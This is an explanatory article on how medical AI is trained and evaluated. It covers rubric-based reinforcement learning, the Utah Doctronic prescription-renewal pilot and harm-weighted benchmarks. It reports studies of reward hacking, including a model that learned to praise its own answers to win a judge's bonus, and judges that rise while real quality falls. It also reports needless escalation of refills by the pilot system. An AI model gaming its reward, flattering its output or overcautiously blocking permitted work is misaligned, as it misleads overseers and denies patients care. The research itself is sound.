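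The collapse may therefore have been due more to how the team fine-tuned this model than to the content of the answers. It is also weak evidence about copying doctors in particular, since Ye and colleagues don't say who wrote the ideal answers. The table from Gunjal and colleagues is better evidence of the downsides of copying.

### Is the test biased towards rubrics?

Both teams trained their models on HealthBench rubrics, or very similar ones, and then tested the models with HealthBench rubrics. The test used different conversations, but a model could still learn what usually scores well under such rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that testing on the same kind of material amplified their gains. The model that copied expert answers was at a disadvantage on the test because it had no training in meeting criteria.

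Some evidence suggests that the benefit extends further. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the rubric-trained model did up to 7% better, in relative terms, than one trained on unguided ratings. The test was multiple choice, so covering more points could not earn extra marks, but it did not test medical advice.

Answers in the Ant Group experiment also grew longer during training, until they reached the maximum length the team allowed. In a later version, where the model graded its own answers during training, its score reached 0.500. Its answers were more complete and took better account of context, but they were less concise, clear and readable. A patient may well miss one urgent instruction in several pages of sound advice.

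### When the judge gives credit by mistake

A model trained to raise a score may do so without improving its answers, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in medical training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the judges' decisions.

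The team looked at criteria that the judge had begun to credit since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier. It counted a credit as wrong only if all three checking models rejected it. The share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

If a criterion requires an answer to name both fever and a stiff neck as reasons to seek help, the judge may still give credit to an answer that names only fever. Accepting part of a requirement in this way accounted for 36% of wrong credits across the medical runs and similar ones in science. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied or left unsupported, and in the rest it accepted a related but different point. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but only about a seventh as many.

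Training with the weak judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 21.4% to 29.3%, but the score then fell to 27.7%. The weak judge's own scores kept rising during that decline, so a developer who watched only those would have had no reason to stop training. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% and stayed near there.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately built flaws into the judge. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with an ordinary judge, then with one that gave a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as a favoured word, a blessing or praise for the answer itself. Before this training, the model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training with the ordinary judge raised the score to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1, as the model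 learned to compliment its own answers while their content got worse.

This experiment shows how much damage a bias can do, but not how common such biases are, because real judges rarely have such a simple flaw. Wang and colleagues also found that models exploited a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. If warm answers also tend to be better, models could learn early to exploit a judge's bias toward warmth.

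### When the rubric leaves something out

A perfect judge would not solve the problem if the rubric were incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three leading models compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The three models preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

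Without the rubric, their ratings for completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63 out of 7 after training. Ratings for factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, and for conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. The rubrics therefore did more to discourage errors of omission than errors of commission. It is much easier to list what an answer should mention than every way it could mislead. Similarly, Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the criteria for common mistakes from their rubrics made no difference to the score, perhaps because these model-written criteria did not cover the mistakes that mattered.

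These preferences come from language models, not patients or doctors. The three models' judgments of whether answers met individual criteria matched those of medical experts reasonably well, but that is little evidence that their overall preferences would match too. The models were also instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to mark down long lists with several errors, which may have counted against the trained model.

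The effect was smaller on HealthBench, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults. The overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41, even though the same model's HealthBench score rose from 21.2% to 30.8%. A model can therefore gain almost ten points on this benchmark while strong judges rate its answers slightly worse, which is a reason to be cautious about the gains that Gunjal and colleagues and Ye and colleagues report.

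### Correcting the replies before copying them

Developers can also apply explicit criteria to the replies and then train by copying as before. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with the HealthCareMagic replies used to train ChatDoctor. They first had GPT-5.6 Sol rate about 100,000 replies for risk to patients, and it rated only 27.68% as relatively safe.

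The criteria behind that figure include overconfident diagnosis and practising medicine without a licence. A doctor may diagnose and prescribe, but a chatbot that writes the same thing can break both rules. Some replies may therefore have been fine when the doctor sent them but unsuitable for a chatbot to copy, so the figure does not mean that nearly three-quarters of the doctors gave dangerous advice.

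GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote 45,000 of the replies to reduce the risks, and clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the rewrites. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on 50,000 unscreened replies. They also fine-tuned fresh copies of both models, for the same number of training steps, on a safety-oriented set made up mostly of rewritten replies. Another model judged how safely each fine-tuned model answered the questions in PatientSafetyBench, a test of risks to patients. On a sample of answers, its judgments matched clinicians' 88.8% of the time.

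| Model and training replies | Safe answers | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unscreened | 37.98% | 19.94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety-oriented | 74.68% | 19.80% |
| Qwen3-8B, unscreened | 69.74% | 33.46% |
| Qwen3-8B, safety-oriented | 86.27% | 33.02% |

Training on the safer replies nearly doubled Llama's share of safe answers and barely lowered its HealthBench score, so a developer who checked only HealthBench would have seen almost no sign of the difference in safety. Training on an equal mix of the two sets gave the best HealthBench scores, 21.28% for Llama and 34.20% for Qwen, and a level of safety between those from each set alone.

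These figures compare models trained on two sets of replies, not a model before and after fine-tuning, so they don't show how much safety the models lost by copying doctors. Shi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning weakened a model's existing safeguards. Their test favours the rewritten replies, because GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote them to address the same five kinds of risk that PatientSafetyBench covers. But both sets came from the same site and the training method was the same, so the content of the replies must account for most of the gap.

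### Doctors' answers as a source of criteria

Doctors' knowledge was useful in most of these experiments, but it helped more when developers turned it into criteria than when a model copied what doctors wrote. HuatuoGPT's reinforcement learning checked an answer's accuracy against the doctor's diagnosis. In the HealthBench comparison, a model trained with rubrics derived from expert answers scored 15.5 points higher than one trained to copy such answers. Ye and colleagues found that training on synthetic examples and rubrics helped, but less than training on ones that physicians had prepared.

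A side experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues suggests why criteria are so useful. The untrained model's answers earned 75% of the available credit when its instructions included the rubric, and 25% when they did not. Training with the weak judge never raised the score above 38% when the model could not see the rubric. The small model could evidently write much better answers when its instructions specified what they had to contain. Part of this gain is trivial, because about half of the rubrics' weight was for stating specific facts, which the model could repeat from the rubric. But a criterion such as "tell the patient when to seek help" contains no medical knowledge, so the model still has to work out which symptoms matter.

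Criteria drawn from a doctor's answer can carry over its mistakes. If the reference answer about bicarbonate had given the wrong dose, the rubric would have made that dose an essential criterion, and training would have rewarded every answer that repeated it. Omissions are easier to repair, because a rubric can include a warning that the doctor left out. Gunjal and colleagues allowed for this by telling their rubric-writing model that the reference answer was "not necessarily exhaustive". But the model, or a physician checking its work, would still have to identify the missing warning.

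## Agreement with doctors' decisions as a reason to let a system act

An agreement rate compares a system's decisions with a doctor's and ignores the wording, so it avoids the worst fault of similarity scores. But if a system nearly always makes the same decision as a doctor, people are also tempted to conclude that it might be able to decide without one.

Utah is testing that idea in a pilot that began in January 2026. An AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions. A patient asks for another 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug a clinician has already prescribed. The system asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then either recommends the renewal or passes the request to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. State and federal laws don't normally allow this, but Utah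 waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The main evidence of the system's performance in Doctronic's proposal, included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), is a study of 500 urgent-care cases. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these data convinced the company's founders that the system could handle renewals, and impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

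### How the study counted a match

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 consecutive online urgent-care visits from the first week of March 2025. Each patient first chatted with Doctronic's system, which wrote a note listing at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. A clinician then saw the patient by video and wrote a separate note. The clinician had received the system's note beforehand and was free to use it.

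OpenAI's GPT-4 compared the two notes and found the same leading diagnosis in 405 cases (81%) and compatible plans in 496 (99.2%). Plans can match when diagnoses don't, because many minor illnesses have the same treatment. GPT-4's instructions also defined a match loosely. Two plans matched if their "core therapeutic approach" was similar, or if one contained everything in the other and more, so a one-line plan could match a long one. Plans also matched when only one called for a confirming test, as long as both led to the same treatment.

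GPT-4 also scored how similarly a physician would understand the patient from each note. The average score was 6.1 out of 10, where 4 to 6 meant moderate differences and 7 to 9 meant close alignment. Such a score is hard to reconcile with near-perfect agreement, unless the test for matching plans was very easy to pass.

One published example shows how easily a system's plan could be counted as matching the clinician's. A 41-year-old woman had a sore throat, a headache and an upset stomach. The system's leading diagnosis was a viral infection, and it suggested amoxicillin only if a test confirmed strep throat. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep, and decided to treat the mother for strep too. Under "Plan", the clinician wrote "Reviewed plan of care from intake with patient", apparently meaning the system's plan. GPT-4 counted the two plans as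 a match.

GPT-4 could also be too strict. In another example, both notes recommended an endoscopy and omeprazole for a man with acid reflux who had trouble swallowing, yet GPT-4 counted the plans as a mismatch.

A mismatch isn't necessarily the system's mistake, either. A woman who had just finished antibiotics for a urinary infection reported pain in her side. The system recommended urine tests and a scan, while the clinician suggested ibuprofen and watching for further symptoms. A physician who reviewed the case preferred the system's note. It was one of 97 pairs of notes whose leading diagnoses GPT-4 had not counted as matching, although 405 matches should leave only 95. The physician preferred the system's note in 35 pairs and the clinician's in nine, judged the diagnoses to be the same in another 36, and could not pick a winner in the remaining 17. These verdicts favour the system,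 but they come from one reviewer who could tell which notes were the system's.

A system can also disagree with clinicians often and still make good recommendations. Hayat and colleagues cite an evaluation of K Health's rival system, which agreed with clinicians in only 56.8% of 461 visits. Experts rated 77.1% of its recommendations optimal, compared with 67.1% of the clinicians' final ones. Judged by agreement alone, K Health's system would rank far behind Doctronic's, though the studies may have defined a match differently.

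Hayat and colleagues, who all own shares in Doctronic, acknowledge most of these problems. They write that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy", that nobody followed up the patients, and that seeing the system's note first may have biased the clinicians towards it. But Doctronic's proposal to Utah cites the study as evidence of the system's "accuracy".

### From sore throats to long-term medicines

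The most common conditions in the study were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis. The system's main diagnosis was high blood pressure in nine of the 500 cases and an underactive thyroid in five, so the study included few patients who would typically ask for a renewal.

Urgent care and prescription renewal also involve different decisions. An urgent-care clinician has to work out what a new complaint is and what to do about it. A clinician renewing a prescription already knows the diagnosis and the drug, and has to decide whether the drug has become unsafe or useless for the patient. Agreement with clinicians about sore throats is therefore weak evidence that a system renewing prescriptions will notice when a patient's kidneys are failing.

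Doctronic's proposal calls a routine refill a "lower risk patient encounter". This is probably true of most refills, since someone doing well on a stable dose should usually keep taking it, and running out can be dangerous. But the main medical reason for checking is to find the few patients who should not simply continue. When nearly every request should be approved, a system can agree with doctors almost all the time and still miss those patients.

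### What the agreement rate leaves out

Four mismatches in 500 cases is a rate of 0.8%. With so few mismatches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2%, or 200 to 2,000 mismatches per 100,000 cases.

Rarer failures may not appear at all. If a system makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 1,000 cases, the chance that a test of 500 cases contains no example is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{500} \approx 0.61$$

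The test would therefore miss the problem 61% of the time. A developer would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one instance of it, and someone would still have to recognize that instance as a mistake.

Larger samples don't reveal mistakes that the doctor makes too. Suppose two systems each handle 1,000 renewal requests, and a doctor independently decides each request. An expert who knows all the facts then checks every decision.

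| | Both right | Only doctor right | Only system right | Both wrong | Agreement | System's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 980 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 98% | 1% |
| System B | 940 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 98% | 5% |

System B makes five times as many errors as System A, but both agree with doctors equally often. When there are only two possible decisions, a system and a doctor who are both wrong have made the same decision, so their errors count as agreement. The difference in errors shows up only when the expert checks the decisions.

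Easy cases can also hide poor performance on hard ones. If 950 of 1,000 requests are routine and the system agrees with the doctor on all of them, it needs to agree on only 30 of the 50 difficult ones to reach 98% agreement. If doctors approved 95% of requests, a program that approved every request without reading it would agree with them 95% of the time.

Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

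$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the system and the doctors each approve. The program that approves everything has a kappa of 0, because its 95% agreement is exactly the agreement expected by chance. Kappa reveals when a system relies on easy cases, but it can't distinguish shared mistakes from shared correct decisions.

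### The pilot's first five months

Utah's contract requires Doctronic to report agreement rates every month, and in May 2026 the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describe the results. The system recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed the rest to a doctor. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the system's decisions.

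For 91% of the renewals the system recommended, the first doctor to review the request agreed that renewal was appropriate. For the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then reviewed the request. The second doctor found about two-thirds of these renewals appropriate, which brought the share that either doctor found appropriate to 97%.

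The 91% figure is the better measure of agreement with a doctor. The second doctor saw only the requests that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the figure but never lower it. The second doctor might also have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved. If two doctors each independently approved 91% of requests, more than 99% of requests would have at least one approval, but only 83% would have both.

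Reviewers agreed with the system's caution in 69% of the requests it passed to a doctor and found it excessive in 31%. If those percentages cover every escalation, about 9% of all requests went to a doctor unnecessarily, and the first reviewer agreed with the system about 85% of the time overall. According to TechTarget, the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was not rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

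Such tuning needs care, because an agreement rate counts all disagreements equally. An unnecessary escalation usually takes up some of the patient's time, but wrongly renewing a blood thinner could cause a serious bleed. A change that removed ten unnecessary escalations and added one dangerous renewal would raise the agreement rate.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. This comparison is sensible because a system can't be expected to agree with every doctor when doctors disagree among themselves. But the slides give no figures, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small.

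### The medical board objects

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. It also argued that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

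The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that in the current phase a licensed physician approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It also invited the board to examine the agreement rates.

This is a good answer to the charge that patients were already in danger, but it relies on the doctors' checks, which the pilot is meant to reduce. It doesn't show that patients would be safe if doctors stopped reviewing every request.

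The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic had analysed the disagreements between its system and the doctors, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are more informative than an agreement rate because they reflect how much harm a disagreement could do. But they leave out cases where the system and the doctor made the same mistake. The state also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

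The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, wrote to the board in June that agreement rates, "standing alone", do not establish that the system is safe to use independently. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses clinically significant problems or wrongly approves or denies refills. The college wants the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until such evidence exists.

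### The argument over patient records

Critics also objected that the system did not have patients' full medical records. It relied on what patients told it and on Surescripts data on what pharmacies had dispensed. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) acknowledged how much these sources leave out. A full record may contain a recent kidney test, a blood pressure that has fallen too low, a new pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug.

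The office argued that ordinary care often lacks this information too. Pharmacists in most states can dispense an emergency refill from their own records, telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, and clinicians covering a colleague's inbox may approve requests with little review. Requiring full records would therefore hold the system to a higher standard than other channels. It would also exclude some patients who most need another way to get their medicine. The office cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

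But the office conceded that this comparison is "not a complete defense". An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Missing records also matter most in chronic disease, because the decision depends on what has changed since the last visit. The office wrote that emergency prescribing and long-term renewals should not be treated as interchangeable, and that urgent care is similar to emergency care in this respect. This distinction also weakens the case for using the 99.2% figure to support renewals.

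The office considered requiring either access to records or a free video visit, and also considered leaving the pilot unchanged. It chose a compromise in which Doctronic must recommend that patients share their records or book the free visit, and must record their reasons if they decline. The office argued, among other things, that the list of eligible drugs already excluded those for which records matter most.

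The rest of the memorandum weakens that argument. The office says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but then proposes requiring current laboratory results for the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug. It also proposes removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. These sensible safeguards came from clinical concerns about particular drugs, not from the agreement rate. A system could have matched its reviewers on every flecainide request without anyone learning that the drug should not have been on the list.

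The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a statement in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Officials reasoned that the company was in practice exercising clinical judgment and so should not be able to disclaim the duties that go with that judgment.

### When doctors stop checking every case

The pilot has three phases. In phase one, doctors approve renewals before they go to the pharmacy. In phase two, they review decisions afterwards, and in phase three they check only a random sample. Accounts differ on when phase one ends and how many decisions doctors review in phase two. Mello (2026), in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, reports that phase one covers 250 patients, while Medical Economics (2026) reports 250 decisions for each class of drug. For phase two, Healthesystems reports that doctors review every decision for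 the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports a 10% sample. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months.

If a dangerous mistake occurs once in 1,000 renewals, 250 renewals would contain no example of it 78% of the time. Doctors would have a much better chance of finding a problem confined to one kind of drug if they checked 250 decisions in each class rather than 250 patients. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that supports the board, warned that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

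How many cases doctors should check also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose a state let an AI system issue new acne prescriptions, choosing only from a short list of creams. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews each decision afterwards for the next 400.

If a system makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 prescriptions on average, and each patient gets one prescription, there is a 90% chance that the first 100 patients would include no example of it. With 500 patients, the number in Doctronic's study, the chance would still be 61%. Samples of this size may be enough to find common problems with acne creams, but are too small to rule out rare, serious errors with blood thinners.

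### Is the reviewing doctor's approval independent evidence?

A doctor's agreement with a system is less useful when both rely on the same information. Utah's reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate based on what the system had gathered. If the system didn't ask about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the reviewer might approve the blood thinner for the same reason the system did. Hidden context makes a doctor's reply unsafe to copy because the doctor knew more than the model, but here the doctor may know no more than the system, so both can easily make the same mistake.

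The reviewers also see the system's recommendation before they decide. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients chatted with AMIE, a diagnostic system, before an urgent-care visit. In 25 of 44 responses, doctors said the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did during the visit. Most of the doctors found the chats harmless, and the changes may well have been improvements. But a doctor can't independently check a system that has influenced their decision.

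The American College of Physicians calls one form of this influence automation bias, in which clinicians trust a computer's recommendation too much. It can make a system look better than it is. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 renewals, 20 of which are dangerous mistakes, and reviewers approve all the correct ones. A careful reviewer who catches 18 of the mistakes agrees with the system 98.2% of the time. A hurried reviewer who catches only six agrees 99.4% of the time. The state would therefore see a higher agreement rate from the reviewer who let 14 mistakes through instead of two.

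Researchers can measure how often doctors miss errors by planting some. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients, some containing deliberate mistakes, and found that doctors missed errors. Because the researchers knew where the mistakes were, they could count how many the doctors missed, which an agreement rate doesn't measure.

Doctors don't accept everything an AI system writes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials made little use of AI-drafted replies and almost always edited the ones they sent. But editing a draft is different from approving a prescription renewal, which offers only a few choices. A doctor may also change the tone of a reply without noticing that the dose is wrong.

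Hayat and colleagues recommend testing clinicians who haven't seen the system's notes. Utah could do this by giving doctors some requests with the patient's full record but without the system's recommendation. It could also plant unsafe requests among the real ones and follow patients after their renewals. The state has started an independent evaluation, which should reduce the conflict of interest in having Doctronic's own doctors judge its system. But if the new reviewers read only what the system collected, they won't see the missing kidney test either.

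## Judging advice against clinical standards

When a chatbot and a doctor make the same decision, someone still has to judge how it would affect the patient to know whether it is correct. The main alternative to matching doctors' replies is to collect such judgments in advance and score the chatbot's advice against them, regardless of how the advice is worded or what any one doctor wrote.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces NOHARM, one of the most detailed benchmarks for judging medical advice against clinical standards. Its 2026 version measures how much harm a system's recommendations could do in 100 specialist consultations, and includes a trial in which practising doctors took the same test.

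### From a specialist's reply to a list of actions

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care physician writes to a specialist about a patient, and the specialist reads the chart and sends back recommendations. Wu and colleagues therefore started with doctors' written replies, as ChatDoctor's developers did. Three physicians sampled from 4,356 consultations and picked 149 that were clinically important and detailed enough to use. They altered details such as exact ages and laboratory values to protect the patients' identities.

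Specialists from different institutions then reviewed the cases. In 61% of them, the team made minor changes to the recommendations, such as adding a test or an acceptable alternative, or filled in missing details about the patient. The researchers don't say how many changes were of each kind, so 61% is not an error rate for specialists. But the original replies came from specialists who had the chart open, and the team had picked them partly for their detail. Since most of these cases still needed revision, replies written in a hurry are unlikely to be ready for use as a standard. The final set has ten cases from each of ten specialties, and every specialist who reviewed a case had to approve it.

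Wu and colleagues asked eight language models to suggest both good and bad actions for every case, rather than using the corrected replies as the answer key. Merging duplicates reduced the 17,278 suggestions to 4,249 distinct actions, or about 42 per case. Each is a single step, such as ordering a particular blood test, starting a drug at a stated dose, or sending the patient to the emergency department. A physician checked that every action was plausible.

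This list makes omissions much easier to find, because specialists only have to recognize the warnings that matter instead of thinking of every one themselves, as they do when writing a reply. One of the Hannover centre's answers, to the doctor whose patient was taking ramipril, didn't mention potassium. The same experts would probably have rated "check potassium" highly if they had been shown it.

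### Rating each action from 1 to 9

Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action without seeing one another's ratings, for a total of 12,747 ratings. The scale comes from the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles developed in the 1980s to study the overuse and underuse of medical procedures. Raters judge whether an action's expected benefit to the patient outweighs its expected harm, ignoring cost. A rating of 1 to 3 means the action is inappropriate, 4 to 6 means the balance is uncertain, and 7 to 9 means the action is appropriate.

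Wu and colleagues combined this scale with the World Health Organization's definitions of harm severity. The further an action's rating is from 5, the worse the harm if the advice gets that action wrong.

| Rating | If the advice includes the action | If the advice leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | No error | Severe error of omission |
| 8 | No error | Moderate error of omission |
| 7 | No error | Mild error of omission |
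| 4 to 6 | No error | No error |
| 3 | Mild error of commission | No error |
| 2 | Moderate error of commission | No error |
| 1 | Severe error of commission | No error |

An error counts as severe only if all three raters judged it severe. If two of them give an action a 9 and the third gives it an 8, leaving it out is a moderate error. This rule prevents one unusually worried specialist from making an error count as severe, but it also lets one unusually relaxed specialist downgrade an error that the other two judged severe.

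The three ratings fell within a three-point span, such as 7, 8 and 9, for 95.5% of the actions classed as appropriate or inappropriate. That is close agreement, but the figure excludes the actions classed as uncertain, which would tend to include any that one rater scored 9 and another scored 2.

### Scoring one case

Wu and colleagues use an uncomplicated urinary tract infection as a simplified example. The ratings in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

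| Action | Ratings | Error if the advice gets it wrong | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a urine test | 8, 8, 8 | Moderate omission | 8 |
| Prescribe nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic, for five days | 9, 9, 8 | Moderate omission | 8 |
| Say to seek help for fever or pain in the side | 9, 9, 9 | Severe omission | 24 |
| Order a CT scan | 3, 3, 3 | Mild commission | 1 |
| Prescribe an opioid for the pain | 2, 2, 2 | Moderate commission | 8 |

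A model judge lists the actions in an answer and matches them to the rated ones. Recall is the weight of the appropriate actions that the answer covers, divided by the weight of all the appropriate actions. Precision is the weight of the appropriate actions in the answer, divided by the weight of everything in the answer that matches the list. The main score is an F1 that combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

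Suppose a doctor writes, "Send in a urine sample and take nitrofurantoin for five days." A chatbot that copies this reply has a precision of 16/16 (1) and a recall of 16/40 (0.40), so its F1 is 0.57. It also makes a severe error of omission by leaving out the warning signs that the infection has reached the kidneys. Another chatbot gives the same advice with the warning, but also orders a needless CT scan. Its precision is 40/41 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.99. A score based on similarity to the doctor's reply would rank the first chatbot higher.

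Wu and colleagues chose the weights of 1, 8 and 24 partly to keep the ranking of models stable, so the weights don't mean that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

### What the systems got wrong

The main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates. Developers have since released stronger general models, so the ranking will become outdated sooner than the method.

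These rates describe what could happen if someone followed the advice exactly and did nothing else, not how many patients were injured. For comparison, Wu and colleagues also scored doing nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Doing nothing includes every possible error of omission, so 37% is also the share of cases in which leaving something out could count as severe. The worst system made severe errors in about two-thirds as many cases as doing nothing did.

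Omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors. Doctors' replies also leave something out more often than they say something false, but the scoring exaggerates the share of omissions. The judge often counted an action as missing when the answer had implied it. A harmful recommendation also lowers the score only if it matches an action on the list, so a system would lose no points for a dangerous recommendation that none of the eight models had suggested.

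Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model or a doctor may not treat as part of the job. Telling the general models to be complete raised their scores, so some omissions reflect how the models interpreted the task rather than gaps in their knowledge. But when the researchers excluded whole categories of action, including counselling, the systems' ranking barely changed.

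The team also tested ten altered versions of each case. Specialists had confirmed that the changes, such as an extra item in the medical history, should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on these versions. A model that gives safe advice for one description of a problem may therefore give unsafe advice when another patient describes the same problem with different irrelevant details.

### Doctors took the same test

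In the randomized study, 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases. They wrote two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 through a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The same judge scored their plans against the same ratings, and the doctors received nearly the same instructions as the models.

Physicians scored higher with access to AI, through either the chat window or tools they chose themselves, but still scored below leading models working alone. Those who used the chat window sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left sound recommendations from GPT-5.4 out of their plans. They also included appropriate actions that the model had missed. Wu and colleagues calculate that combining the physicians' own ideas with everything GPT-5.4 recommended would have produced plans that outscored both the physicians'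 and the model's. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that physicians would have accepted all of the model's suggestions.

The test-takers were generalists and specialists had set the standard, so the result doesn't show that models know more than specialists. A physician who left an action out of a written plan might still have taken it in the clinic, because doctors leave obvious steps unwritten, especially when they will carry out the plan themselves. But if a chatbot copied such plans, patients couldn't be expected to fill in the missing steps.

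### Asking doctors about the whole answer

A simpler design is to show doctors a complete answer and ask whether it is good enough. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues put 222 questions about internal medicine, women's health and children's health to four chatbots in late 2024. Fifteen physicians assessed the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

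An answer was "acceptable" if it was as good as one that a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty would write. Anything worse was "problematic", and the physicians rating the answers could say why. They could mark an answer as unsafe if acting on any part of it could harm the patient. They could also mark it for false content, missing information, failure to ask an essential question, or poor writing. The instructions' examples of missing information included advice on a child's fever that leaves out the emergency rule for young babies.

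The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. Claude's answers were unsafe 5% of the time, compared with 13% for both GPT-4o and Llama. All of these models are now several generations old, but their faults are still instructive. The most common was failing to ask for the patient's history. In one case, GPT-4o suggested water or diluted fruit juice for a constipated baby without asking the baby's age, although infants under six months shouldn't have water.

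A physician reading a whole answer can object to a mistake that nobody foresaw. Draelos and colleagues criticize HealthBench because its rubrics penalize only the unsafe statements that a clinician thought to list for that question, and there are endless ways to give bad advice. NOHARM has the same weakness, though collecting bad ideas from eight models probably reduces it.

This flexibility makes the marking hard to repeat. Only one physician assessed the answers to each question, so the study can't show how much a stricter or more lenient one would have changed the results. Every new model also needs new physicians to assess it. No doctor answered the questions, so the board-certified physician in the definition is hypothetical. More than a quarter of the doctors' replies in the AskDocs study fell short of "acceptable", though on a different scale, so this standard is probably closer to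 what doctors think they should write than to what they do write.

### Tying the criteria to guidelines

Criteria that rest on published guidelines depend less on who does the marking. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, describe 1,536 Chinese-language test items with 6,411 criteria. The team linked every criterion that makes a medical claim to a passage in a guideline, consensus statement, textbook or similar source. Anyone who disputes a mark can read the passage. When a guideline changes, the team can find and review the criteria that depend on it.

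Zhao and colleagues tested ten systems on three kinds of item. On multiple-choice questions about what a guideline recommends, every system scored at least 97.5%. On short cases that stated the clinical question, the systems earned between 29% and 66% of the available points. On the hardest items, which gave a patient's full laboratory report with little background and no stated problem, they earned between 18% and 45%. On these items, the systems averaged 77% for spotting the relevant results but only 16% for recommending what to do next.

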